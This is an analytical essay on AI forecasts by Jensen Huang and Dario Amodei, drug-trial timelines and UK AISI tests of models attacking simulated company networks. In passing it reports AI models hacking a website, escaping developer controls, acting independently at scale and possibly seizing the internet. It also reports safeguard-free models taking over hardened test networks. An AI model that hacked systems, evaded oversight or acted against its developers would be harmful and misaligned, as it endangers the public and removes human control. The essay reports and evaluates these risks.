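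The modest definition makes Huang's statements consistent. A program that can produce a hit app but can't build a chip company is no threat to governments, so a person can believe that such programs exist today and that a system able to dominate the world is very far off. People who treat every product launch as a step towards doom tend to blur the difference between useful agents and such a system.

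But Huang blurred them too in September, when he used the word AGI without qualifying it. A reader who took it in its usual sense would have concluded that machines now match people across most mental work. If they do, it is hard to argue that the next step up is a galactic timescale away, particularly when the machines can help build their successors.

### Zero, and a date with no year

"Not by 2030" is a better forecast than most of the dismissals from the 2010s because it includes a year. It may also be right, since someone can think AI has a serious chance of killing everyone this century and still expect the world to survive past 2030. Huang also has a fair complaint about the other side's numbers. When the podcaster Ezra Klein asked him about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI causes societal collapse, Huang replied that a figure doesn't become scientific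 because it comes from a scientist. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Hinton had already called such estimates a "wild guess".

Zero is also a guess, and a much bolder one than 10%. Someone who gives an event a one-in-a-thousand chance can still change their mind. If they see evidence that is 100 times more likely when the danger is real than when it isn't, odds of 1 to 999 become 100 to 999, a probability of about 9%. Someone who starts at zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, because multiplying zero by any number gives zero.

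Huang probably didn't mean "zero" literally. People often say it when they mean "very unlikely", and he had used the same figure for agents building Nvidia. In an earlier interview, he gave no direct answer when asked about Elon Musk's 20% estimate, and said that nobody really knows how AI will affect our lives, according to TechSpot. That position was easier to defend. The difference between "very unlikely" and "impossible" also matters for policy, because a 0.1% chance of losing eight billion people would justify spending a lot of money that a 0% chance would not.

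If the world survives 2030, that will be only slight evidence for Huang's figure over a 5% chance of the world ending, because someone who gave the 5% figure would also have expected it to survive. A more useful test would measure how often less extreme events occur, such as AI systems escaping their developers' controls.

"Biblical scales" can't be tested. The Sun takes more than 200 million years to orbit the galaxy, and Huang obviously wasn't forecasting that. But since he didn't mean it literally, nobody can tell whether he meant 50 years or 5,000, and the difference determines whether anyone now alive should care. The only firm part of the January forecast was that god AI wouldn't arrive within about a year. Nvidia is much more exact about its sales. In August it forecast revenue of $108 billion for the quarter then under way.

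### Whose motives?

Huang has offered several explanations of why other people warn of doom. In January he suggested that they wanted regulations that would suffocate start-ups, though he said he couldn't guess what they had in mind. In May he said that some chief executives who issue such warnings have a "God complex" (Ma, 2026, *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'*). On 10 September he told a Goldman Sachs conference that there was so much talk of cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch products. "And what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked (Axios, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*). He told CBS that the companies actually wanted relief from existing laws. A company could want both new regulations and relief from old laws, but Huang's explanations are suspicions, and he told CBS that he didn't know the companies' motives.

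He said in that interview that the claims made "no sense to me, so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons". His charge of bad faith rests on his belief that the warnings are wrong, so it can't also be evidence that they are.

Critics have made the same kind of charge against him. When Huang declared that Astra was AGI, the AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether he had a financial incentive to do so. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang calls the AI jobs panic 'complete nonsense'* raised the question of whether he was right or "just talking his book", and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, called him an unreliable narrator. The incentive is large. Nvidia took in $96 billion in one quarter of 2026, more than double what it took in a year earlier, and it would presumably lose sales if a government slowed AI down.

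Even so, it is hard to infer anyone's forecast here from their interests. Hong (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*, notes that developing AI at full speed sells chips, but heavy spending on protection against rogue agents would too. On 28 September, less than three weeks after Huang accused others of creating a problem to sell the remedy, Nvidia launched a platform for keeping AI agents under control. The company said the platform could have stopped OpenAI's models from hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On the other side, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both Nvidia customers, have called for a slowdown that would delay their own products. Anthropic's Dario Amodei expects great benefits and great dangers within the same few years, and a company can use either prospect to raise money.

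None of these motives settles the forecast. If Huang sold all his shares tomorrow, the chance of catastrophe would stay where it was.

### The five questions

Huang is fairly clear about what capability each date assumes. He defined god AI himself, and although Fridman supplied the definition of AGI in March, Huang explained what he thought would satisfy it.

He accounts less well for the lag between a capability and its effects. His five-year estimate for biology is for when AI will understand the machinery. If that happens in 2031 and drugs still take the usual 12 to 15 years, the first resulting medicines would reach patients between 2043 and 2046. Huang, who turned 63 in 2026, may well live to take them, but ending disease would require many more drugs. MedCity News reported in January that no company had yet brought a fully AI-designed drug to market. For the danger, he instead dated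 the final outcome, the end of the world, and said nothing about when a system able to cause it might exist.

The only year for which Huang gave a probability is 2030, at 0%. He gave no figure for 2035 or 2050. He expressed confidence about the cures and gave a number of years, but no probability, so readers can't compare the two forecasts directly.

Salian reports in *CEOs of NVIDIA and Lilly Share 'Blueprint for What Is Possible'* that Huang told the drug industry in January that AI had advanced a million times in ten years, and promised it the same adventure over the next ten. In his account, that progress brings cures closer but leaves god AI as far away as before. His reason is that cheaper AI should also be safer. He told No Priors that if running an AI costs almost nothing, millions of other AIs can watch any single one. This is a testable claim that safeguards will hold. Huang sets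 a high standard for reliability elsewhere, saying that when an industrial robot works 90% of the time, customers care only about the 10% when it fails, and want something like 99.9999%. He gave no comparable figure for AIs that guard other AIs.

Huang's favourite example suggests that he might not accept his own reasoning if benefit and danger were swapped. Hinton once predicted that AI would soon make radiologists unnecessary. According to Huang, AI became better than people at reading scans around 2020, yet the number of radiologists grew because reading scans was only one part of their job of diagnosing disease. He tells this story to show that alarming forecasts go wrong even when the technology arrives on time. The same reasoning applies to forecasts of benefit, because designing a molecule is only one task in producing a cure, which would still need trials, manufacturing and regulatory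 approval in 2031.

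## Anthropic's forecasts: cures and catastrophe within the same decade

Jensen Huang said how many years the cures would take but gave no timeline for the danger. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has dated both, and his dates fall within about ten years of each other. In two essays, he explains both forecasts at length and attributes the cures and the catastrophes to one kind of machine, so he clearly thinks they share a capability.

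### Fifty to 100 years of biology in five to ten

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes the benefits of what he calls powerful AI. Such a system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and it could work alone for weeks on a task and direct laboratory equipment through a computer. Millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed. He summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

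Amodei's main forecast was that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years of its arrival. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but might also take much longer, and he set the question of timing aside for the rest of the essay.

The forecast depends on AI speeding up discovery about tenfold. Amodei, a former biologist, thinks that roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of the progress in biology. Very few scientists make these discoveries, and often the same people make several, which suggests to him that a shortage of talent limits progress. Many discoveries could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Amodei doubts that AI could speed up discovery a hundredfold, because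 cells grow at their own pace and some experiments can't begin until others have finished.

Other people can check each step of this argument, but the evidence for the tenfold figure, which Amodei calls a guess, is thin. The same researchers may keep making discoveries because early success brings them money and good students, and a discovery that seems needlessly delayed in hindsight may have had to wait for another tool.

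He also wrote that he means AI as a virtual biologist that designs experiments, has them carried out and invents new methods, though people often assume he means a tool for analysing data. His forecast therefore doesn't support the easiest way of separating the cures from the danger, which is to say that the cures will come from narrow programs like AlphaFold.

Amodei's forecasts varied by disease. He thought cancer deaths and new cases could both fall by 95% or more, though some rare and difficult cancers might persist. He expected AI to make Alzheimer's disease preventable, but thought existing damage might be very hard to reverse. For heart disease, which he grouped with various other ailments, he predicted better treatment. He guessed that most mental illness could probably be cured, though conditions rooted in brain structure, such as psychopathy, would be harder.

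Amodei's aim for cancer goes further than the trend he cites for it. He noted that cancer death rates had fallen by about 2% a year for decades, and concluded that human scientists were already on track to eliminate most cancer this century. At 2% a year, the death rate falls by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100. A 95% cut takes about 148 years. Even if AI fits a century of ordinary progress into a decade, the death rate would still be more than an eighth of today's. AI would have to do more than speed up the trend, and although it might, the trend isn't evidence that it will.

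Amodei wrote that all of this could happen in seven to 12 years on an "aggressive" timeline, or between late 2031 and late 2036. He said his list of cures didn't rest on any rigorous method and would almost certainly prove wrong in its details. He also said he was describing a world in which "everything goes right".

### The dangers, from the same definition

On 26 January 2026 Amodei published a companion essay on the risks, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He repeated his definition of powerful AI from the first essay and said that this was the level of AI that worried him. He now saw a decent chance that it would arrive within one to two years, and a very strong chance within the next few.

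Amodei asked readers to imagine that a country of 50 million geniuses appeared around 2027, and to think about it as a national security adviser would. The geniuses might have hostile aims of their own. If they obeyed orders instead, terrorists might use them to kill on a much larger scale, or a government or company might use them to seize power. Even a peaceful country of geniuses could put huge numbers of people out of work. His last category was side effects that are hard to foresee, some of which come from the cures themselves. For instance, efforts to make people more intelligent might also make them less stable.

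Amodei gave dates for only some of these dangers. In the essay, he repeated his 2025 forecast that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He thought models without safeguards were probably close to being able to guide someone with a science degree but no biology degree through the whole process of making a biological weapon. He thought an attack probably would not follow immediately, but he saw a serious risk that over a few years, with millions of users, there would be a major attack that could kill millions. He gave no year for AI turning against people, and he rejected the view that theory shows this to be inevitable or even probable.

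In September 2026 he warned of a different and much closer danger, that AI might be only six to 12 months from being able to seize the whole internet with a swarm of agents (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

In a footnote to the January essay, Amodei wrote that even if powerful AI is only one to two years away, many of its consequences, "both positive and negative", may take a few years longer. Huang, by contrast, allowed almost no lag for the cures, and for the danger he dated only the final outcome.

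The lags differ in length, however. Amodei expects jobs to be disrupted before powerful AI arrives or soon after, and the cures to take five to ten years from its arrival. His schedule therefore puts most of the danger first. People would have to live with powerful AI for years before it cured the diseases, and the safeguards would have to work throughout that time.

### "Less than a decade"

On 10 November 2026, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic released a 42-minute video for investors. In the part that drew the most attention, Dario Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade" (TechSpot, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer*, 2026).

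Less than a decade from the video means before November 2036. In his first essay, the cures come five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. To meet that deadline, powerful AI must exist by November 2031 if the cures take five years, and must have existed by the month of the video if they take ten. Arrival in late 2028 would leave eight years for the cures, and arrival in late 2030 would leave six.

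The promise about diseases therefore implies that powerful AI will arrive between about now and late 2031. Amodei uses the same definition of powerful AI in both essays, so the dangers that require it also become possible by late 2031. An investor who believes the cures will come on time has to believe that too, though the harms themselves might come later or never.

| Event | What Amodei said | In calendar years |
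|---|---|---|
| Half of entry-level white-collar jobs displaced | Could happen in one to five years (2025) | 2026 to 2030 |
| AI able to lead a takeover of the internet | Could happen in six to 12 months (September 2026) | March to September 2027 |
| Powerful AI | Could be one to two years away, or considerably more (January 2026) | 2027 or 2028 at the early end |
| Major biological attack | Serious risk over a few years | No year |
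| Most diseases defeated | Seven to 12 years on an aggressive timeline (October 2024) | 2031 to 2036 |
| Four groups of diseases "relics of the past" | Will happen in less than a decade (November 2026) | Before late 2036 |

These dates are fairly consistent, but only if powerful AI arrives early. If it arrived in January 2028, two years after the second essay, the cures would come five to ten years later, between 2033 and 2038, and that range includes the deadline in the video. Toby Ord's median for a somewhat different threshold is 2038, and counting from then puts the cures between 2043 and 2048.

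People can also use the schedule to check the promise well before 2036. If no "country of geniuses" exists by the end of 2031, the claim in the video will have failed by Amodei's own timeline, regardless of medical progress by then.

### Conditions that dropped out

EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) compared the video with the 2024 essay and found two large differences. The essay's forecast was counted from the arrival of powerful AI, so it had no fixed calendar year, and each of the four diseases had its own qualified aim. The video gave one deadline and one outcome for all four.

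The change matters most to people who are already ill. Under the essay's forecast, the world might learn to prevent Alzheimer's but still be unable to help someone who developed it in 2033. For heart disease, the forecast has gone from "improved treatment" to near disappearance. Amodei also thought in 2024 that perhaps half of AI's health benefits would reach the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI. A disease that still killed people there would be a relic only in rich countries.

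He hedged the forecast with "I think", and in a separate remark he said AI could bring an "age of miracles" if "we do this right". The grand language wasn't entirely new. In 2024 he had hoped that today's children would grow up to think of disease the way people now think of scurvy.

For the four diseases to be relics by late 2036, powerful AI has to arrive in time, it has to speed up biology about as much as Amodei guesses, and no catastrophe can prevent it. If each of these has an 80% chance given that the ones before it hold, the chance of all three is about 51%. To be 90% sure of the outcome, someone would need to be about 97% sure of each. Amodei gave no percentage in the passage about diseases, but "will be" sounds much closer to 90% than to 51%.

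The third condition also limits how likely the cures can be. Someone who sees a 20% chance that a catastrophe will stop medical research before 2036 can give the cures at most an 80% chance of arriving by then. The possibility of slow progress or difficult biology lowers that figure further.

### Ninety-three pages of risk

On 26 October, two weeks before the video, Anthropic filed the document that US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. By Ortutay's count, 93 of the document's 335 pages describe risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the filing by Elon Musk's SpaceX. A chart in Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts Anthropic's risk section at 69,800 words and Meta's at 15,600.

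Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to adopt adequate safety measures, and that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".

None of these warnings includes a year. In their letter to shareholders, the founders gave equal weight to benefits and dangers, again without dates, when they wrote that they had started Anthropic largely to help the world "realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers".

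A lawyer has good reason to leave the dates out of a risk section. Investors who lose money can sue a company for hiding an important risk, but their case is much weaker if the company described that risk before they bought. Risk sections grow long because adding a paragraph is easier than facing an expensive lawsuit over an omission. Warning that AI "could" cause a catastrophe gives most of the legal protection available. Adding "by 2031" would protect the company no better and would give critics a prediction to check.

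Extinction fits awkwardly into this system. Before the filing, the website The State of AI pointed out that disclosure rules assume the worst outcome is financial. If AI killed everyone, no shareholders would be left to sue. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* included a mock warning that the company could not guarantee its products wouldn't cause civilisation to collapse, and the filing's actual wording turned out to be fairly similar.

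Anthropic wrote less about catastrophe than the page count suggests, because the 93 pages also cover ordinary troubles such as losing key staff. Mowshowitz (2026) read the filing closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and found that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats most failures to control its models as routine, and plays the danger down "quite a lot". He thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company.

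A sales video, by contrast, is meant to sell shares. Investors pay for future profits, and they pay less for profits that are further away. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a dollar of profit in ten years is worth about 39 cents today, and a dollar in 30 years about six cents. A cure expected in 2036 therefore raises the share price much more than the same cure expected in 2056. The seller also gains by making the cure sound certain, since an investor who gives it a 50% chance should pay half as much for its profits as one who is sure.

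Given their purposes, the filing and the video would look roughly the same whatever Amodei believes. The filing is therefore weak evidence that he fears extinction soon, and the video is weak evidence that he expects the cures by 2036. The essays are better evidence of both, because he wrote them long before the share sale and nobody required him to include the hopes or the fears.

### Three months after calling it a cliché

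In August 2026, weeks before the expected listing, Amodei said the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not delivered, according to *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* (Constantin, 2026). *앤트로픽 CEO "암·알츠하이머 10년내 과거 유물 될 것"* (박, 2026) reports that he also said the best way to win over sceptics would be to actually cure cancer. He added that promising AI would cure it had become more of a cliché than an inspiration, and that most people found the promise deceptive.

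He made the promise to investors three months later. His forecast needn't have changed in between, but he knew it would sound like a sales line to the public. In 2024 he had explained that Anthropic said little about AI's benefits partly because it didn't want to look like a propagandist, and that spending too much time "talking your book", or promoting your own investments, was bad for the soul. Anthropic also has more to promote now, having bought several biotechnology start-ups and announced in October that it had begun looking for drugs of its own.

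The reaction was mostly scornful. TechSpot reports that some medical experts agreed AI could do a lot against cancer and Alzheimer's, but saw no chance of a complete cure within ten years because long-term trials take so much time. Amodei had addressed part of this objection in a 2024 essay, arguing that trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, so detecting their effect takes a huge study, and that very effective drugs get through faster. He had more room to be careful in the essay, and he didn't promise complete cures there, which is the claim the experts rejected.

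Rami Elghandour, a biotechnology executive, said that putting such claims in a share offering reeked "of desperation". Desperation seems an unlikely motive, since Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's reading of the filing. But it had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, so it had plenty of reason to want more money.

About a week earlier, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, predicted that the next 12 to 18 months would bring major AI advances in health and biology, including in treating disease, and that AI might eventually make death a choice. The first prediction, due between November 2027 and May 2028, is so vague that almost any good laboratory result would satisfy it, and the far larger prediction about death has no date. Amodei set a deadline for a specific and enormous result, which makes his forecast easier to mock but also easier to test.

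### Same dates, different confidence

Amodei's record supports the charge of selective dating only in part. He hasn't predicted a later date for the danger to protect his case for the cures. He published his essay on the danger when, as he noted, politicians had lost interest in AI risk, and he gave his warning about the internet weeks before he asked the public to buy shares. He also had a personal reason to hope for early cures. *At Anthropic’s $81 Billion Nasdaq Debut, Dario Amodei Spoke About His Father* (Singh, 2026) reports that when the shares began trading on 19 November, he spoke about his father, for whom a medical breakthrough had come too late. Someone reasoning only from that hope would probably also find a way to conclude that AI is harmless.

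He gives the same years for the benefits and the dangers, but he has predicted the benefits with more confidence. In January he wrote that nothing in his essay on the dangers was meant to communicate "certainty or even likelihood". In November he told investors that the four diseases will be relics, whereas he has said only that AI could take over the internet and could displace half of entry-level office workers.

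Part of the difference has an innocent explanation. Amodei thinks people can overcome the dangers if they act carefully, and he calls the odds good. Someone with that view expects the cures but not the catastrophe, and will naturally say "will" about one and "could" about the other. But the cures then depend on people overcoming the dangers. He partly acknowledged this in the video, saying that the company that "gets the risks right" will be the one society trusts to build the benefits. That turns the danger into a reason to buy Anthropic's shares. The remarks TechSpot quotes give a deadline for the cures but not for the risks.

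The most plausible reading is that Amodei believes in one schedule and tells different audiences different parts of it. Nothing he told investors about timing contradicts the essays. But investors would have had to read both essays to learn that his deadline for the cures implies that a machine he considers capable of taking over the world will be on the market, or at least in a laboratory, by 2031.

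### Building the thing he warns about

Amodei expects AI's benefits and dangers within the same period, which leaves him more exposed to the objection that his company is building AI even though he thinks the danger may be a year or two away. Andrew Ng could build AI with a clear conscience in 2015 because he thought the danger might be hundreds of years away. Quartz described Amodei's January essay as a warning delivered "from a podium built out of venture capital".

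In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei argued that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, is "fundamentally untenable" because if one company doesn't build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. This defence doesn't depend on dates. He wanted the democracies to deny those countries advanced chips and use the few years gained to build more carefully. He also listed AI companies among the groups that might misuse the technology to seize power, and admitted that this was awkward for him to say as the head of one.

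The argument works only if Anthropic speeds up the race very little, or makes it enough safer to compensate. "Nearly as fast" implies that Anthropic does speed it up somewhat. Suppose it brings powerful AI forward by six months. The cures, if they come at all, would come six months sooner and save a great many lives, but everyone working on safeguards would have six months less. Whether that is better overall depends on how much safer Anthropic makes the result, which the schedule doesn't show.

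Amodei has called for a slowdown, but Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company and will otherwise slow down only if the whole industry does. He also thinks its core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. That fits the view that one company can't stop the race, but it also means that Anthropic is trying to make the early date come true.

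The share sale has made critics more doubtful that Anthropic would give up money for safety. *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (McQue, 2026) reports their view that public ownership will test the company's promise to put safety ahead of commercial success. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes the company's bitter split with the safety movement that helped create it. Many people in that movement agree with Amodei that the danger is close, and they see a short timeline as the main reason to stop building.

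## How long a cure takes and how long an attack takes

Dario Amodei's schedule puts the cures five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, but some of the dangers only months after. Drug trials and hacking tests provide a check on such estimates because they record how long the practical steps have taken.

### From target to pharmacy

Drug research usually begins with a target, often a protein that seems to play a part in a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target and test it in cells and animals. If it looks safe enough, doctors give it to people in three phases of trials, and then a regulator decides whether to approve it. The whole process can take up to 15 years and $2.6 billion, according to *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026).

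For the three phases, the table uses figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* quotes.

| Stage | Who takes part | Usual length | Share that move on | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target and a molecule | Nobody (cells and animals) | Several years | Very few | Shorten it a great deal |
| Phase 1: is it safe, and at what dose? | 20 to 100 people | Several months | About 70% | Supply safer molecules |
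| Phase 2: does it seem to work? | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | About 33% | Supply better targets |
| Phase 3: does it beat the alternative? | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | 25 to 30% | Help to find patients |
| FDA review | Nobody | Roughly 6 to 12 months | Most | Speed up the paperwork |

Of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1, about 70 reach phase 2, 23 reach phase 3, and six or seven reach the FDA's review. If "several months" means half a year, the trials and the review take between two and a half and seven and a half years, ignoring gaps between phases. That leaves about half of the usual 12 to 15 years for the work before the first volunteer takes the drug. Most of the time AI saves could come from this early work, because software can search through many targets and far more molecules than chemists can make.

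AI could also help by choosing drug candidates that fail less often. A company needs about 15 drugs in phase 1 to get one through phase 3. If AI doubled the share that pass phase 2, the company would need about eight. Each trial would take just as long, but patients would wait through fewer failures.

### Where AI-designed drugs stand

By October 2026 no drug that AI had discovered or designed had full FDA approval. Three candidates are well advanced.

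| Drug | Condition | Stage | Results so far | Next date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib (Takeda) | Psoriasis | FDA review | Clear or almost clear skin at 16 weeks in 69 to 71% of patients, against 11 to 13% on a placebo | Decision in March 2027 |
| Rentosertib (Insilico Medicine) | Scarring of the lungs | Phase 3, about 320 patients | Lung capacity up by 98.4 ml on the top dose after 12 weeks, and down by 20.3 ml on a placebo (71 patients) | Main results around October 2029 |
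| GB-0895 (Generate Biomedicines) | Severe asthma | Two phase 3 trials, 786 people each | None yet from phase 3 | Main results in late 2028 or early 2029 |

Zasocitinib is the closest to approval but has the weakest claim to be an AI drug. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it by using machine learning and physics-based simulation to assess more than 13,000 compounds, and the protein it acts on was already a known target. Nimbus's head of research said that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use". It does seem to be a good drug. It beat Sotyktu, a rival pill from Bristol Myers Squibb, in a direct comparison, as Gardner reported in *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (2026). The FDA gave it a priority review and should decide in mid-March, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Nimbus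 identified the compound in 2020, so if the FDA approves it then, even this successful drug will have taken about seven years to reach approval.

Rentosertib is a better test of AI, because Insilico used generative AI to find both the target and the molecule. The company says it took about 30 months to get from the target to the first human trial, perhaps half the usual time. The pace after that looks ordinary, since volunteers first took the drug around the start of 2022 and the main phase 3 results are due nearly eight years later. A lead investigator expects approval three to four years after phase 3 began in September 2026, but three years would put approval before the main results are due. The early evidence is also thin, because Insilico split its 71 patients between several doses and a placebo.

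Enrolling patients slows the asthma trials, and that delay is unrelated to chemistry. Generate treated its first patient in January 2026 and doesn't expect to finish enrollment until the first half of 2028.

Bilodeau reports that AI-discovered drugs tend to do better than others in phase 1, but the advantage may not last. If it doesn't, the reason may be that phase 1 mostly tests whether a molecule is safe, which software can help predict, whereas phase 2 tests whether the theory of the disease was right. Verge Genomics used AI to find a drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, but the drug never got beyond an early trial.

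This record is weak evidence of what much stronger AI could do. Zasocitinib and rentosertib both come from software at least five years old, and current systems may find far better candidates. But those candidates would still have to go through trials.

### How fast a trial can go

The Covid vaccines are the best evidence that trials can go much faster. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and US regulators authorised the first vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, 11 months later. Companies overlapped the phases of their trials, and governments paid for manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The virus was also spreading so quickly that Pfizer's trial of about 43,000 people took only a few months to reach 170 infections, 162 in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group. The vaccines relied on decades of earlier research, but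 the 11 months show that much of the usual delay comes from money and caution.

Zasocitinib's results support Amodei's argument that very effective drugs get through trials faster, at least when it comes to proving that a drug works. By a standard rule of thumb, if a drug clears the skin of 70% of patients, compared with 12% on a placebo, a trial needs only about a dozen people in each group to prove the benefit. For a weak drug that raised the figure from 12% to 17%, it would need nearly 800 in each.

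Takeda's phase 3 data cover nearly 3,000 people, according to HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026). Regulators also want to know about rare harms, which are no easier to find when a drug is powerful. If a side effect strikes one patient in 1,000, a company has to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. It also has to treat patients for two years to find harms that take that long to appear.

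Researchers can also save time with a surrogate measure, an early sign that stands in for the outcome patients care about. In HIV trials, they measure the virus in the blood instead of waiting for people to fall ill, and this has worked very well. But a surrogate can mislead. During the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, assuming this would prevent sudden death, until a trial found that patients on the drugs died more often.

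Alzheimer's trials are much harder to speed up. The damage starts perhaps 20 years before the symptoms, so a preventive drug would be tested on healthy people in their fifties. Even if it worked perfectly, their memories would be no better than the placebo group's until that group began to decline. Using a surrogate measure would be quicker but risky. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab because it cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, although its trials gave conflicting results on whether patients benefited. Its maker abandoned it in 2024.

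Ageing is harder still. Nobody can prove within ten years that a pill lets 50-year-olds live to 110.

The media entrepreneur Arianna Huffington (2026) argues more broadly against expecting cures soon in *We Need a Cure for AI Health Hype*. She quotes Demis Hassabis saying that AI might cure all disease "maybe within the next decade or so". Her main objection is that about 80% of chronic disease and early death comes from how people live, including what they eat and how they sleep. This isn't very convincing, because a drug can treat a disease whatever caused it. Statins reduce the risk of a heart attack in people who eat badly, and the new weight-loss drugs act on appetite itself. Huffington also founded a company that sells programmes for changing habits, so her forecast, too, suits her business.

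She quotes two better objections. The cardiologist Eric Topol says there is "no precedent" for new drugs changing everything in five or ten years, though powerful AI would have no precedent either. Catherine Young, a fellow at Harvard, points out that cancer is more than 200 diseases, with different causes and mechanisms. Companies could test cures for many of them at once, but they would need enough patients and hospitals for all those trials. The time trials take is a stronger reason for doubt than the lack of precedent. If a drug takes seven years to get from molecule to approval, one that reaches patients in 2036 has to exist by 2029.

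### Eight months of hacking tests

A software attack doesn't require trial volunteers or regulatory approval. Once an AI system can break into a network, whoever controls it can use it for an attack the same day.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds imitation company networks and measures how far models get in attacking them. In 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first to take over one of these networks from start to finish, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The network was small and weakly defended. The attack had 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take people about 20 hours, and the model succeeded in three of ten attempts. AISI warned that nobody was defending the network and that the model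 faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether the model would beat a well-defended target.

By May a newer version of the same model had succeeded in six of ten attempts, and in three of ten on a second network that no model had beaten before. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task AI could complete was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling in a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is a nearly sixfold increase in a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend as well. The estimate has weaknesses, since AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the newest models completed nearly all of them.

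On 1 December AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest network so far, which has much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took it over in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls this a "rapid advance" since April. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (Geo News, 2026) reports that the speed of progress surprised even the testers.

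The test was still easier than a real attack on a careful company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, found more modest progress on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the "Elite" ones. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out its "Critical" level for the model. A model can reach that level by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal.

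Even with those allowances, AI went from occasionally winning on a weak network to consistently winning on a hardened one in under eight months. That is less than the year each lung patient in Insilico's phase 3 trial will spend on the treatment.

Most attackers can't get Astra without its safeguards, but they may not have to wait long for something similar. In 2025 AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were six to ten months behind the best models, and the gap has since narrowed. AISI cautions that this doesn't show whether open-weight models will match the latest jumps as quickly.

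### The slow work of patching

AI also helps defenders find and fix software flaws, and this benefit has come quickly. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saying that major technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of Linux, which runs a large share of the world's servers, had patched more than 1,000 in the previous month.

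A patch protects a system only after it is installed. To install it, an organisation has to find every affected machine, check that the update won't break anything, and sometimes shut down a system that people are using. Once the patch is public, attackers can study it to find the weakness it fixes. NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026) told organisations to get ready for fixes to "decades of technical debt", meaning old weaknesses that nobody had paid to repair.

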